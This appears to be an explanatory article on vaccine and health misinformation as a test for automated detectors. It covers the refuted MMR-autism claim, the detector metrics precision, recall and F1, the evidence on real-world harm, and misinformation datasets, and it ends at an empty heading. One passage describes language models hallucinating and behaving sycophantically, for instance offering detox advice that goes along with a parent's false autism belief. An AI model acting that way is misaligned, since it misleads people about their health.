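# Health and vaccine misinformation as a test for automated detection

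## What do health misinformation and automated detection mean?

Health misinformation is false or misleading information about disease, medicine or vaccines. Automated detection uses software to find it, usually in social media posts, news articles or web pages, where far more text appears each day than people could check by hand. Much of the newer software runs on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These chatbots also answer health questions from the public, so they can spread false claims as well as detect them.

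One review of health research found 75 different definitions of misinformation and related terms, according to *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The report defines misinformation as information that asserts or implies claims "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time". Under this definition, a claim can start or stop counting as misinformation as new evidence arrives.

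The committee deliberately left intent out of that definition. Other scholars include it. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects rival definitions, one of which counts a falsehood as misinformation only if its creator meant no harm. The committee objected that intent belongs to a person, not to a piece of information, and that it is very hard to establish once a post has passed through a network of people. Leaving intent out suits software, which often has only the text to go on. Misinformation here therefore means a false or misleading claim, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is misinformation spread by someone who knows it is false.

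A father who believes the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, and posts it, is spreading misinformation. A supplement seller who posts the same claim knowing it is false is spreading disinformation. If the two posts use the same words, software that sees only the text cannot tell them apart.

Vaccine-skeptical content is content that discourages vaccination, whether or not anything in it is false. "My daughter ran a fever for two days after her MMR and I'm not taking her back for the second dose" is vaccine-skeptical, and probably every word of it is true. Vaccine hesitancy is a behavior, delaying or refusing vaccination when vaccines are available. The parent is hesitant if they cancel the child's appointment, but a family with no clinic in reach is not. Hesitancy doesn't require a false belief, since some people weigh a small risk differently than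 their doctor does.

True statements that leave people believing something false are awkward to classify. The National Academies' example is an accurate Washington Post headline from 2022, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of COVID deaths". This can happen even when a vaccine works well. Suppose, for illustration, that 9,500 of 10,000 frail elderly people are vaccinated, and that COVID-19 kills 1% of them and 5% of the 500 who are unvaccinated. That makes 95 deaths among the vaccinated and 25 among the unvaccinated, although the vaccine cut the risk of death by 80%. Anti-vaccine groups shared the headline as proof that the vaccines had failed, and that implied claim is misinformation even though the headline was correct.

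### Where the MMR-autism claim came from

The claim became famous through a paper in the medical journal The Lancet. *Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia, non-specific colitis, and pervasive developmental disorder in children* (Wakefield, Murch and colleagues, 1998) described twelve children at a London hospital who had lost skills such as speech and had bowel trouble. For eight of them, the parents or a doctor linked the first behavioural symptoms to the MMR shot, which had come 6.3 days earlier on average. The study did not compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children, and its text included the sentence "We did not prove an association". But Andrew Wakefield made categorical claims at a press conference, according to the review *Paracetamol in pregnancy*. Vaccination in Britain dropped, and measles came back.

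Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation in 2004. The Lancet (2010), in a *Retraction* under the paper's own title, withdrew the whole paper after a ruling by the regulator of British doctors. The editors cited false statements about how the children had come to the hospital and about ethical approval. In *Wakefield’s article linking MMR with autism was fraudulent*, Godlee, Smith and Marcovitch (2011), editors of the medical journal BMJ, based the charge of fraud on work by the journalist Brian Deer. He had compared the published cases with the children's medical records and found misstatements or undisclosed changes in all twelve.

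Fraud in one paper doesn't show that the vaccine is harmless, which took separate evidence to establish. The review *Vaccine Safety* explains that the signs of autism tend to appear at about the age when children get the MMR shot, so some children will show them soon after it by coincidence, as parents observed. Testing whether the vaccine also plays a role requires comparing large groups. A Danish study, *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2019), covered 657,461 children, of whom 6,517 received an autism diagnosis. It calculated a hazard ratio, which is roughly the rate of diagnosis among vaccinated children divided by the rate among unvaccinated children, adjusted for other risk factors. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The study found a ratio of 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02, so the top of the interval corresponds to an increase of only 2%. Children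 with an autistic sibling, who might have been more vulnerable, showed no consistent increase either. The researchers did not check individual medical charts, but errors there would have to be related to vaccination status to hide a real effect.

Studies with other designs support the same conclusion. If the vaccine made children regress, regression should have become more common among autistic children after its introduction. The review *Does Vaccination Increase the Risk of Autism Spectrum Disorder?* lists a 2001 study by Fombonne and Chakrabarti that found regression in 15.6% of the autistic children in the later sample, compared with 18.4% in the earlier one. In November 2025, an advisory committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) reviewed 31 studies from the previous fifteen years and again found no causal link, as UN News reported in *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between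 vaccines and autism* (2025).

Eight days before that committee met, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based statement. In The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025), Fombonne, one of the researchers who objected, attributed the change to cherry-picked data and weak fringe studies. In August 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for the MMR vaccine to be split into separate shots, according to Scientific American's *Trump issues executive order aimed at rewriting childhood vaccine schedule* (2026). The claim that vaccines cause autism is about as thoroughly refuted as a medical claim gets, but it still circulates at the highest level of government.

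### What a detector takes in and gives out

A detector is an automated system that judges whether a text contains misinformation. It takes the text as input, sometimes with information such as the date or the account that posted it. It gives either a label ("misinformation" or "not misinformation") or a score, say from 0 to 1, which becomes a label once somebody picks a cutoff. Some detectors also give a written reason.

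Researchers test a detector by running it on a test set, a collection of labelled texts. Each text's verdict is called its reference label, and scoring treats it as correct. These labels usually come from people, who can make mistakes, so strictly speaking a score measures agreement with the labellers. Labellers also have to decide how much text to judge at once. A post that reads "just look at when the symptoms start" hardly makes a claim by itself, but as the fortieth post in a series about vaccines it is part of a false narrative. The National Academies committee considered it an open question whether to judge single claims or whole narratives.

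People often confuse three questions about a post: whether its claim is false, whether the post endorses the claim (researchers call this stance), and whether a machine wrote the text. Any combination of answers is possible.

| Post | Is the claim false? | Does the post endorse it? | Did a machine write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent types "MMR causes autism, keep your kids away from it" | Yes | Yes | No |
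| A parent types "My aunt still thinks MMR causes autism. It doesn't" | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot rewords the warning about MMR and autism for a campaigner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot drafts a clinic's accurate reminder about second doses | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the two warnings are misinformation. Software that searches for the false claim without checking whether the writer endorses it will also flag the parent who is contradicting an aunt and professional fact-checkers. *Trump's False MMR Vaccine Claims* (McDonald, 2026), for example, had to restate the president's suggestion about the vaccine and autism in its opening sentence to reject it. Software that looks for machine-written text would make different mistakes, flagging the clinic's reminder and missing the first parent's warning.

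### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a test set has 100 posts, and 30 of them are misinformation. The base rate, the share of misinformation among all the items a detector checks, is 30%. A detector flags 25 posts, of which 20 are misinformation and 5 are harmless.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are misinformation, here 20 out of 25, or 0.80. Recall is the share of all misinformation posts that the detector flags, here 20 out of 30, or 0.67. The detector missed 10 misinformation posts and wrongly flagged 5 others.

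Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would be 85% here, since the detector also left 65 harmless posts alone. But a program that never flags anything would be right about 70 posts out of 100 and catch no misinformation whatsoever. This is why researchers tend to report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

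This detector's F1 is 0.73. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two numbers than an ordinary average is, so a detector can't get a good F1 if either its precision or its recall is very low. For example, a program that flags all 100 posts has perfect recall and a precision of 0.30. The ordinary average of the two is 0.65, while F1 is 0.46.

F1 still leaves out a lot about how a detector performs. Lowering the cutoff on the same detector makes it flag more items, and the result might look like the middle row below.

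| Detector | Posts flagged | Misinformation caught (of 30) | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 25 | 20 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Eager | 45 | 27 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Flags everything | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

The cautious and eager settings have nearly the same F1, but the eager one catches seven more false posts and flags thirteen more harmless ones. Which is better depends on what happens to flagged posts. If a human reviews each one, the extra flags take some staff time, but if the site deletes them automatically, it silences people who did nothing wrong. Xiong and colleagues describe the two errors as different in kind, since misses let harm grow while false alarms erode users' trust. F1 weights precision and recall equally. Precision also drops when misinformation is rarer than it was in the test set.

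### Language models as judges and as sources

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text that writes and answers in ordinary language. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the actual next word slightly more likely. After a vast number of rounds, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, until it follows instructions. Learning to predict the next word does not itself reward truth. Text from the internet repeats the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism many times, along with the refutations, and a model trained on it learns both.

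The quickest way to turn such a model into a detector is zero-shot use, which means giving it instructions but no labelled examples. Somebody types "Does this post contain a false health claim? Answer yes or no", pastes in the post and uses the answer as the verdict. Switching from vaccines to cancer cures takes at most one new sentence. But the results depend heavily on the wording, and the instruction above doesn't specify how to classify the post from the parent who quotes an aunt.

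Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on labelled examples of one task. A developer might collect several thousand posts with verdicts and adjust the model until its answers match the verdicts. These examples can teach the model how to classify cases like the quoted aunt, but the labels have to be collected first, and the model also learns the labellers' mistakes.

Developers can combine either method with retrieval, which means fetching documents for the model to consult before it answers. Retrieval helps with claims newer than the model's training text, but it makes the verdict depend on the documents. A model that fetched the CDC's vaccine safety page just after the change in November 2025 would have received text that contradicted the evidence.

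Language models label posts for researchers and websites, and they also explain to individual people why a claim is wrong. Precision and recall don't measure how well an explanation works, because that depends on what the reader believes afterwards. Researchers measure this as discernment, the gap between how often people believe true items and how often they believe false ones. If readers believe 80% of true items and 30% of false ones, discernment is 50 points. If a correction makes them more suspicious of everything, so that they believe only 60% of true items and 20% of false ones, discernment falls to 40 points.

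Language models also produce health claims, both true and false. Xiong and colleagues, who analysed 215 papers from 2019 to 2024, found that the fluency that helps models spot and explain a falsehood also helps people produce new versions of it in bulk. Models can also produce misinformation without anyone intending harm. They sometimes "hallucinate", making false statements in a confident and natural style. They also show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. If a parent asks, "my son got autism from his MMR shot, how do I get it out of his system?", a sycophantic answer would offer detox advice without correcting the false claim that the vaccine caused autism.

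## What harm does medical misinformation do when it goes uncaught?

A false post about a vaccine leads to illness only if someone sees it, starts to doubt the vaccine, skips the shot because of that doubt, and then catches the disease. Researchers have measured each of these steps, but rarely more than one in the same people. Estimating how much illness misinformation causes therefore requires combining experiments, polls and disease counts from different populations, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

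### Seeing a false claim and changing your mind

The easiest part to test is whether a false claim changes minds, because researchers can choose at random who sees it. In September 2020, before either country had approved a COVID-19 vaccine, Sahil Loomba, Heidi Larson and colleagues tested this on 4,000 people in the UK and 4,000 in the US. Their paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2021, and Dunning described the experiment for Imperial College London in *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*. In each country, 3,000 people saw misinformation that had spread widely on social media that summer, and 1,000 saw factual information about a COVID-19 vaccine. The researchers asked people before and after how willing they were to take a vaccine.

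At the start, 54.1% of the British respondents and 42.5% of the Americans said they would "definitely" accept a vaccine. Misinformation lowered those shares by 6.2 and 6.4 percentage points, a net loss of about one in nine firm supporters in the UK and one in seven in the US. A comparison group saw factual information instead, because people sometimes change an answer just from being asked twice. Respondents were randomly assigned to see the false posts, so the drop can't be due to the kind of person who goes looking for them. Posts that sounded scientific were associated with larger drops.

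These results measure what people said in a survey, not whether they got vaccinated. Someone who moves from "definitely" to "probably" may still get the shot. About 30% of respondents in both countries leaned towards yes without being sure, and by the end of 2021 roughly nine in ten people aged 12 and over in the UK had received at least one dose. So many people who were unsure in September 2020 got vaccinated anyway, once the vaccine was available and their friends had taken it.

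The survey could also understate the harm. Participants saw a few posts once, but a member of an anti-vaccine group may see such posts every day for years, often from people they like. Larson acknowledged that the study could not reproduce a real social media platform.

Other experiments have found effects of about this size or smaller. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, reviews several of them. In one, people who had read an anti-vaccine conspiracy theory were less likely to say they would immunise a fictitious child. In another, false information about COVID-19 slightly reduced people's intention to get vaccinated and had no effect on their other intentions. The statement describes the average effect on intentions as small.

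In early 2021, the amount of vaccine misinformation that Twitter users in a US county shared predicted changes in that county's vaccine hesitancy two to six days later. This timing is consistent with misinformation causing hesitancy, but a frightening news story could also prompt the posts first and the hesitancy a few days later.

A small effect can add up. Six percent of British adults is more than three million people, but the effect would be that large only if every adult saw such posts, and most people see few. The total harm depends as much on the size of the audience as on persuasion. Allen, Watts and Rand found that on Facebook, the misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged reached far fewer people than unflagged vaccine-skeptical content.

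### Believing a claim and acting on it

Experiments last minutes, so researchers need polls to measure how many people hold false beliefs in ordinary life. In May 2026, the US health policy research organization KFF (2026) asked 2,480 American adults about four false claims. Two-thirds had heard the false claim that the MMR vaccine has been proven to cause autism. Fewer than one in ten were convinced of any of the four, and between 31% and 44% called each one "definitely false". At least half answered "probably true" or "probably false" to each claim, a group KFF calls the "malleable middle".

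How many people have heard a false claim is a poor guide to how many believe it. In KFF polls, the share of adults who had heard that the measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles rose from 18% in March 2024 to 33% in April 2025, and was 29% in May 2026. Between March 2024 and May 2026, the share calling the claim "definitely false" also rose, from 38% to 44%. People may well have heard the claim in news stories that refuted it, which the poll question doesn't distinguish from videos promoting it. The trend for COVID-19 was worse, as the share who were certain that the vaccines had not killed more people than the virus fell from 47% in June 2023 to 39% in May 2026.

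KFF also grouped people by their answers to all four claims. Only 1% confidently accepted all four, while 29% confidently rejected them all. Another 31% gave a mixture of true and false answers and were unsure of at least half of them. Among parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended vaccine for their child, 45% were in this undecided group, which suggests that many of them are more unsure about the claims than convinced by them.

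Parents who had skipped or delayed vaccines were still much more likely to lean towards each false claim. The figures for parents in the table combine "definitely true" and "probably true".

| False claim | Adults who had heard it | Believed by parents who skipped or delayed vaccines | Believed by parents whose children were up to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism | 66% | 57% | 30% |
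| COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus | 46% | 55% | 29% |
| mRNA vaccines can change your DNA | 36% | 52% | 23% |
| The measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles | 29% | 43% | 18% |

The poll can't show that the autism myth caused the 27-point gap on autism. A parent might miss an appointment for some other reason and later come to believe a claim that makes missing it look wise. Distrust of doctors might also lead a parent both to skip vaccines and to believe bad things about them. The gap remained after KFF adjusted for age, education and party, which rules out some explanations of this kind, but KFF didn't adjust for general distrust. The poll also counted parents as skipping if they had missed any recommended childhood vaccine other than the seasonal flu and COVID-19 shots, so some of the 57% may have given their child the MMR shot on time.

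Most parents who think the autism claim is probably or definitely true seem to vaccinate anyway, perhaps because a school requires it or because a doctor they like recommends it. In a 2025 survey by KFF and The Washington Post, 16% of parents reported skipping or delaying a childhood vaccine. If the same share applied in May 2026, then out of 100 parents, 16 would have skipped or delayed a vaccine, and about 9 of those would lean towards the autism claim. About 25 of the other 84 would lean towards it too. So of the roughly 34 parents who lean towards the claim, about 25 would have kept their children up to date, though the exact split depends on the 16%.

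Having a trusted health care provider seems to matter. Among the 16% of adults without one, 46% thought it probably or definitely true that COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus, compared with 24% of adults who had one. The gap remained after adjustment for insurance and demographics. Among adults who used social media for health information at least weekly, 37% leaned towards the autism claim, compared with 16% of those who never did, and there was a similar gap for AI chatbots. It is again unclear which causes which, since people who already doubt their doctor have more reason to look elsewhere for advice.

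### From missed shots to measles

The evidence that skipping vaccination leads to disease is much stronger. Two doses of the MMR vaccine give about 97% protection against measles. If the vaccine did nothing, most measles patients in a mostly vaccinated country would be vaccinated. About 97% of patients in the 2026 US outbreaks were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status, according to CDC data reported in Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026). Some patients of unknown status may have been vaccinated, but far too few to change the conclusion that the vaccine protects people.

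Because of those outbreaks, the US lost the measles elimination status it had held since 2000. A country can have this status and still see cases, because travellers keep bringing the virus in. It loses the status when a single strain, of the same genotype and lineage, circulates without a break for 12 months or more, as Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026) explains. A commission of the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, makes this decision. It looked at vaccination coverage, laboratory evidence on the strains and each country's response.

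On November 17, 2026, PAHO's director, Jarbas Barbosa, accepted the commission's finding that measles had become endemic again in the US, Mexico and Bolivia. Canada had lost its measles elimination status a year earlier, according to PAHO (2025). After the new decision, PAHO (2026) called on governments to close vaccination gaps and improve surveillance and outbreak response. To regain its status, the US has to submit a corrective plan and go at least 12 months without endemic spread.

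Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026) reported that the CDC had confirmed 5,412 measles cases in 2026 by November 12, compared with 2,289 in all of 2025. Three weeks later the count was 6,943, the highest annual total since 1991, and 775 patients had been hospitalized. In the mid-November figures, hospitalization was most common among children under five (17% of those infected) and adults over twenty (15%).

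The number of measles deaths is in dispute. In late November the CDC listed nine, while state figures indicated at least 14, according to The Straits Times' *US CDC reports nine measles-related deaths in 2026* (2026). By December 3 the CDC listed 12, compared with three in 2025. Pennsylvania, which had reported seven of the ten state-counted deaths by mid-November, counts anyone with confirmed measles who dies within 30 days of the first symptoms, unless an unrelated event killed them. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had asked the CDC's director to leave state-reported deaths out of the official tally, citing a lack of evidence that measles was responsible. The CDC is working with state epidemiologists on a common definition.

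In *US Stands To Lose Measles Elimination Status*, Samantaroy (2026) blames "plummeting vaccination rates". National MMR coverage among kindergartners fell from 95.2% in the 2019–2020 school year to 92.4% six years later. Even this modest fall can be enough to make outbreaks grow, because measles is so contagious that each patient infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. Suppose the number is 12 and the vaccine fails in 3% of children. At 95.2% coverage, about 7.7% of children are unprotected, either because they missed the vaccine or because it failed, so each case infects about 12 × 0.077 = 0.9 others and an outbreak shrinks. At 92.4% coverage, 10.4% are unprotected, so each case infects about 12 × 0.104 = 1.2 others and the outbreak grows.

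This model assumes that everybody in the population mixes evenly, whereas real unvaccinated families tend to live near each other, go to the same schools and infect one another first. Even so, it shows that a small average shift in intentions, of the kind that experiments find, could matter a great deal for measles, because a fall of less than three percentage points in coverage leaves a third more children unprotected.

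### Refusing cancer treatment

Harm has also been measured in cancer. *Use of Alternative Medicine for Cancer and Its Impact on Survival* (Johnson, Park and colleagues, 2018) compared 281 patients from a US cancer database who chose alternative medicine instead of any standard treatment with 560 similar patients who received standard care. All had breast, prostate, lung or colorectal cancer that had not spread to distant organs. After five years, about 55% of those who chose alternative medicine were alive, compared with 78% of those who received standard care. The alternative medicine group's risk of death was 2.5 times as high overall, and more than five times as high for breast cancer.

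These patients chose their own treatment, so the two groups may have differed in ways the database didn't record. Still, surgery and chemotherapy have worked in randomised trials, so one would expect refusing them to do serious harm. The link to misinformation is weaker, because the database doesn't record why people refused. Some had presumably believed a false promise of a cure, but others may have feared the side effects or the cost. A misinformation detector could have helped only those who believed such a promise, and nobody knows how many of the 281 did.

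### Other reasons why vaccination falls

Too many children are also missing the measles vaccine, which works, but it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from false claims. In a 2025 statement, PAHO named vaccine hesitancy and limited access in vulnerable rural and urban communities as barriers in the Americas. Poor access can explain why some places always lag. It is a less convincing explanation for a national fall in vaccination after 2019–2020, although clinics did become harder to reach for a while during the pandemic.

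The law also affects how easily doubts about vaccines lead to missed shots. US states require children to have the MMR vaccine before starting school, but most let parents opt out on religious or personal grounds. California ended such exemptions in 2016, and the share of its kindergartners with all required vaccines rose from about 93% to about 96% within a year. Part of that rise came from schools getting stricter about incomplete paperwork. There's no reason to think many parents had changed their minds about vaccines.

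*The US Long Treated Measles as a Preventable Tragedy* (Maxmen, 2026) attributes the resurgence partly to misinformation and to actions during President Trump's second term that hamper public health work. The CDC also rewrote its page on autism in this period. The timing limits how much the government's actions can explain. Children usually get their first MMR dose soon after their first birthday, so those who started kindergarten in autumn 2025 were due theirs around 2021. Official messages from 2025 onwards came too late to affect most decisions about that dose, though they could well be affecting decisions about one-year-olds in 2026. Kennedy and the CDC's director also still recommend the MMR vaccine.

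Distrust is harder to attribute to misinformation because it can be both a cause and a result of believing falsehoods. According to KFF's polling, most Americans lack confidence in agencies such as the CDC to carry out many of their core duties, and fewer than half of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike trust them to base decisions on science. Someone who distrusts these agencies may ignore sound advice without believing any particular myth.

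The best evidence that one false claim can lower vaccination across a whole country comes from England after Wakefield's paper. According to NHS statistics, MMR coverage among two-year-olds fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–2004. Coverage for the other childhood vaccines, which the same clinics gave to the same families, barely changed. Poor access or a general distrust of doctors would have lowered coverage for those vaccines too, so the obvious explanation is the MMR scare, which spread mostly through newspapers and television.

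The recent American decline looks different because kindergarten coverage fell by similar amounts for the MMR, polio, chickenpox and whooping cough vaccines between 2019–2020 and 2024–2025. A myth about MMR and autism can't explain that on its own. General distrust, looser use of exemptions and disruption from the pandemic fit the pattern better, although false claims about COVID-19 vaccines may have fed the distrust.

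## Why are vaccine claims so often used to test detectors?

Health is the most common subject in test sets made of short texts, such as tweets and one-sentence claims. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) collects 75 misinformation test sets, 36 of which consist of short claims. Of those 36, 16 are about health and three are about politics. Fifteen of the health sets cover COVID-19, including two specifically about vaccines. By contrast, eight of the nine sets made of paragraphs or whole articles are about politics.

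Researchers test detectors on vaccine claims partly for reasons to do with medicine, which would hold on any platform in any year, and partly because tweets were easy to download during the pandemic.

### Evidence, recurring myths, experts and stakes

Testing a detector requires correct reference labels, and a few vaccine claims can be labeled with great confidence. Studies of hundreds of thousands of children have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, so a detector that rates a post blaming the vaccine for autism as accurate is wrong.

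Other vaccine claims are less settled. Weinzierl and Harabagiu (2021), in *Automatic Detection of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation with Graph Link Prediction*, built a test set around 17 claims about COVID-19 vaccines that they treated as false. One was that the vaccine alters a person's DNA, which is still false. Another was that immunity from infection is better than immunity from the vaccine. In January 2022 the CDC reported that during the Delta wave in California and New York, unvaccinated people who had recovered from COVID-19 caught it less often than vaccinated people with no earlier infection on record. Vaccination was still the far safer way to become immune, but whether a tweet comparing the two kinds of immunity was false depended on its wording and date.

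Vaccine myths also keep coming back, which makes a test set easier to build. The 17 claims include ones about autism, mercury and tissue from aborted fetuses, all of which opponents had raised against older vaccines. A larger set, *VaccineLies* (Weinzierl and Harabagiu, 2022), lists 48 false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and 21 about the vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Nine themes, such as dangerous ingredients, poor testing and hidden information, appear on both lists. The HPV list has a tenth, that only promiscuous people need the vaccine. With a list like this, labellers can check each tweet against known claims instead of researching it from scratch.

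Themes carry over from one vaccine to another better than specific claims do. The HPV list includes a claim that the vaccine contains borax, while the COVID-19 list includes one about nanotechnology. Weinzierl and Harabagiu trained a detector only on HPV tweets and tested whether it could identify the COVID-19 tweets that mentioned a given myth. It found all of them, but only 58% of the tweets it flagged actually mentioned the myth. About 59% of the COVID-19 pairs of tweet and myth were matches, so a program that labeled every pair a match would have done about as well.

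Another reason is that doctors and public health researchers can label health claims, and sometimes they did. Researchers at a medical school labelled the tweets in the test set *COVIDLIES* (Hossain, Logan and colleagues, 2020), and four medical professionals labelled the Brazilian WhatsApp messages in *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (dos Santos, Reis and colleagues, 2026). But the people who labelled the 6,373 tweets in *Vax-Culture* (2023) had backgrounds in communications and journalism. Paid online workers gave the first labels to the Instagram posts in *Insta-VAX* (Zhou, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2021), and two trained students made the final decisions. Often the medical expertise went mainly into the list of myths. Weinzierl and Harabagiu, for example, at first took theirs from pages by the Mayo Clinic, university hospitals and Wikipedia.

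Nearly all of these papers open with the harm that vaccine misinformation does. In *VaxGuard*, a set of vaccine claims written by language models, Ahmad, Lu and colleagues (2025) cite the Loomba experiment on vaccination intentions, as do Weinzierl and Harabagiu. That harm is a good reason to build a vaccine detector, but it doesn't make vaccines a better test of detectors in general, since an equally dangerous subject may have no reliable labels.

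### Why the data came from Twitter

Researchers studying vaccine misinformation could collect millions of tweets through Twitter's API, which lets programs request data directly. For *ANTi-Vax*, Hayawi, Shahriar and colleagues (2021) collected 15.5 million English tweets between December 2020 and July 2021 by searching for "vaccine" and the names of five manufacturers or brands. For *COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy on Social Media*, Muric, Wu and Ferrara (2021) downloaded 135 million tweets from 70,000 accounts that had spread anti-vaccine narratives.

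Other platforms were harder to study than Twitter. *Network embedding aided vaccine skepticism detection* points out that Facebook, the most popular social network in Central and Eastern Europe, had no public API. *Temporal analysis and opinion dynamics of COVID-19 vaccination tweets* lists Twitter's "soft policy" towards developers among its reasons for using tweets. Weinzierl and Harabagiu instead cite the large amount of vaccine discussion on Twitter. WhatsApp has more than 120 million users in Brazil, but dos Santos and colleagues found that most public vaccine datasets still come from Twitter.

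Tweets became harder to collect when Twitter ended free API access in 2023. Twitter's terms also allowed researchers to publish only tweet IDs, so anyone who uses a test set has to download the texts again, and deleted tweets are gone. Ismail, Hussein and colleagues (2023), in *Aspect-based classification of vaccine misinformation*, could recover only about 12,000 of the 15,000 labelled tweets in ANTi-Vax. Two teams that report scores on the same test set may therefore have used different tweets.

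### The main test sets

*CoAID* (Cui and Lee, 2020), one of the first misinformation datasets of the pandemic, contains news articles, short claims and social media posts from December 2019 to September 2020, before the COVID-19 vaccination campaigns. Fact-checking sites had debunked each of the fake articles. Cui and Lee counted an article as true if it came from one of nine outlets they considered reliable, such as the WHO or WebMD, without checking it individually.

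This method makes it easy for a detector to learn the wrong thing. One of the true claims in CoAID reads "5G mobile networks DO NOT spread COVID-19", and a program could learn from such examples that denials are true. When Thibault and colleagues trained a simple program on only the 40 most frequent words in each test set, it predicted the labels in CoAID far better than chance. They also concluded that more than a quarter of CoAID's items may be impossible to judge.

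To build COVIDLies, Hossain and colleagues took 86 misconceptions from a Wikipedia article, used software to find the tweets most similar to each one, and recorded whether each tweet agreed with the misconception, disagreed with it or took no stance. In 85% of the pairs the tweet took no stance, often because the software had fetched something irrelevant. Some of the misconceptions were not medical, such as "Democrats are using the coronavirus situation to harm President Trump", which no clinical trial can settle. Another was "We're very close to a vaccine". It was fair to call that a misconception in the spring of 2020, but regulators authorised the first vaccines that December.

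Weinzierl and Harabagiu applied the same design to vaccines in CoVaxLies (2021), which they later enlarged into VaccineLies. For the larger set, they also searched millions of tweets for myths that nobody had listed yet, using leading questions such as why someone was certain that the vaccine had been inadequately tested. Experts then picked out the false claims in the answers. This produced 38 myths about COVID-19 vaccines, only seven of which were among the 17 they already had.

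ANTi-Vax has a simpler format that labels each tweet as either misinformation or a general vaccine tweet. Medical experts checked the labels, but Ismail and colleagues still found "multiple misclassifications" and relabelled the tweets by hand.

General medical datasets usually pair each claim with evidence about it. SciFact (2020) contains about 1,400 claims that experts wrote from research papers, each matched with study abstracts that support or refute it. HealthFC (2024) has 750 health claims in German and English, with verdicts by medical experts. These datasets include a "not enough information" verdict, which datasets of tweets mostly lack.

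Some sets contain no verdict on truth at all. In *VaxxHesitancy* (2023), the labels describe only the writer's attitude to vaccination.

| Test set | Labelled items | Possible labels | Does the label show that a text is false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAID (2020) | 5,177 articles, claims and posts | Fake, true | Yes, mostly according to fact-checkers |
| COVIDLies (2020) | 6,761 pairs of tweet and myth | Agree, disagree, no stance | Yes, if the tweet agrees with a false claim |
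| CoVaxLies (2021), later VaccineLies (2022) | 7,246 tweets, later 14,642 | Accept, reject, no stance | Yes, if the tweet accepts a false claim |
| Insta-VAX (2021) | 4,997 Instagram posts | Anti-vaccine or not; misinformation or not | Yes, the second label |
| ANTi-Vax (2021) | 15,073 tweets | Misinformation, general vaccine tweet | Yes |
| Vax-Culture (2023) | 6,373 tweets | Attitude to vaccines; misinformation or not | Yes, the second label |
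| VaxxHesitancy (2023) | About 3,100 tweets | Pro, anti, hesitant, irrelevant | No |
| SciFact (2020) | About 1,400 claims | Supported, refuted, not enough information | Yes |
| HealthFC (2024) | 750 claims | Supported, refuted, not enough information | Yes |

### Opposing a vaccine and saying something false

Researchers use "stance" to mean either a writer's attitude to a vaccine or their attitude to a particular claim. A post can oppose a vaccine without containing anything false, as when a parent writes that their daughter had a fever after her MMR shot.

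Dos Santos and colleagues list twelve earlier test sets on vaccines and COVID-19. Six of them record only people's attitudes or worries, not whether claims are true. A set's name can also be misleading, as with *Twitter vaccine misinformation data* (2022), whose labels are pro-vaccine, anti-vaccine and neutral.

The effect of this is easiest to see in Insta-VAX, where Zhou and colleagues labelled attitude and falsity separately. Of 4,997 Instagram posts, 1,373 were anti-vaccine, 1,115 contained misinformation, and 1,101 were both. If a perfect detector of anti-vaccine posts were used to find misinformation, it would miss only 14 misinformation posts. Its precision would be 0.80, its recall 0.99 and its F1 0.89. Those scores look good, but 272 of the posts it flagged, or one in five, would not contain misinformation. One of these advertised a sale on anti-vax bracelets.

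The overlap also depends on when people posted, and these posts date from 2011 to 2019. In March 2021, many European countries paused AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine while regulators examined reports of rare blood clots, and the link turned out to be real. A detector of anti-vaccine posts would probably have flagged many accurate ones that month.

The labelling rules for Insta-VAX also blur the distinction between misinformation and opposition to vaccines. They count as misinformation false claims that vaccines are unnecessary, ineffective or dangerous, along with conspiracy theories. The false claim that "once you've had the shot you can't catch COVID" is hard to classify as misinformation under these rules. A detector trained on such labels may learn to associate misinformation only with opposition to vaccines.

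A health department that wants to measure vaccine hesitancy can't rely on a misinformation detector, because the detector would miss people who are hesitant but don't repeat a myth.

A misinformation detector does, however, have to identify attitudes to a particular claim correctly. Of the 9,382 tweets in VaccineLies that mention a myth, 5,085 accept it and 2,811 reject it. A program that flags every mention of a myth would therefore be wrong almost half the time.

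### How far a good result carries

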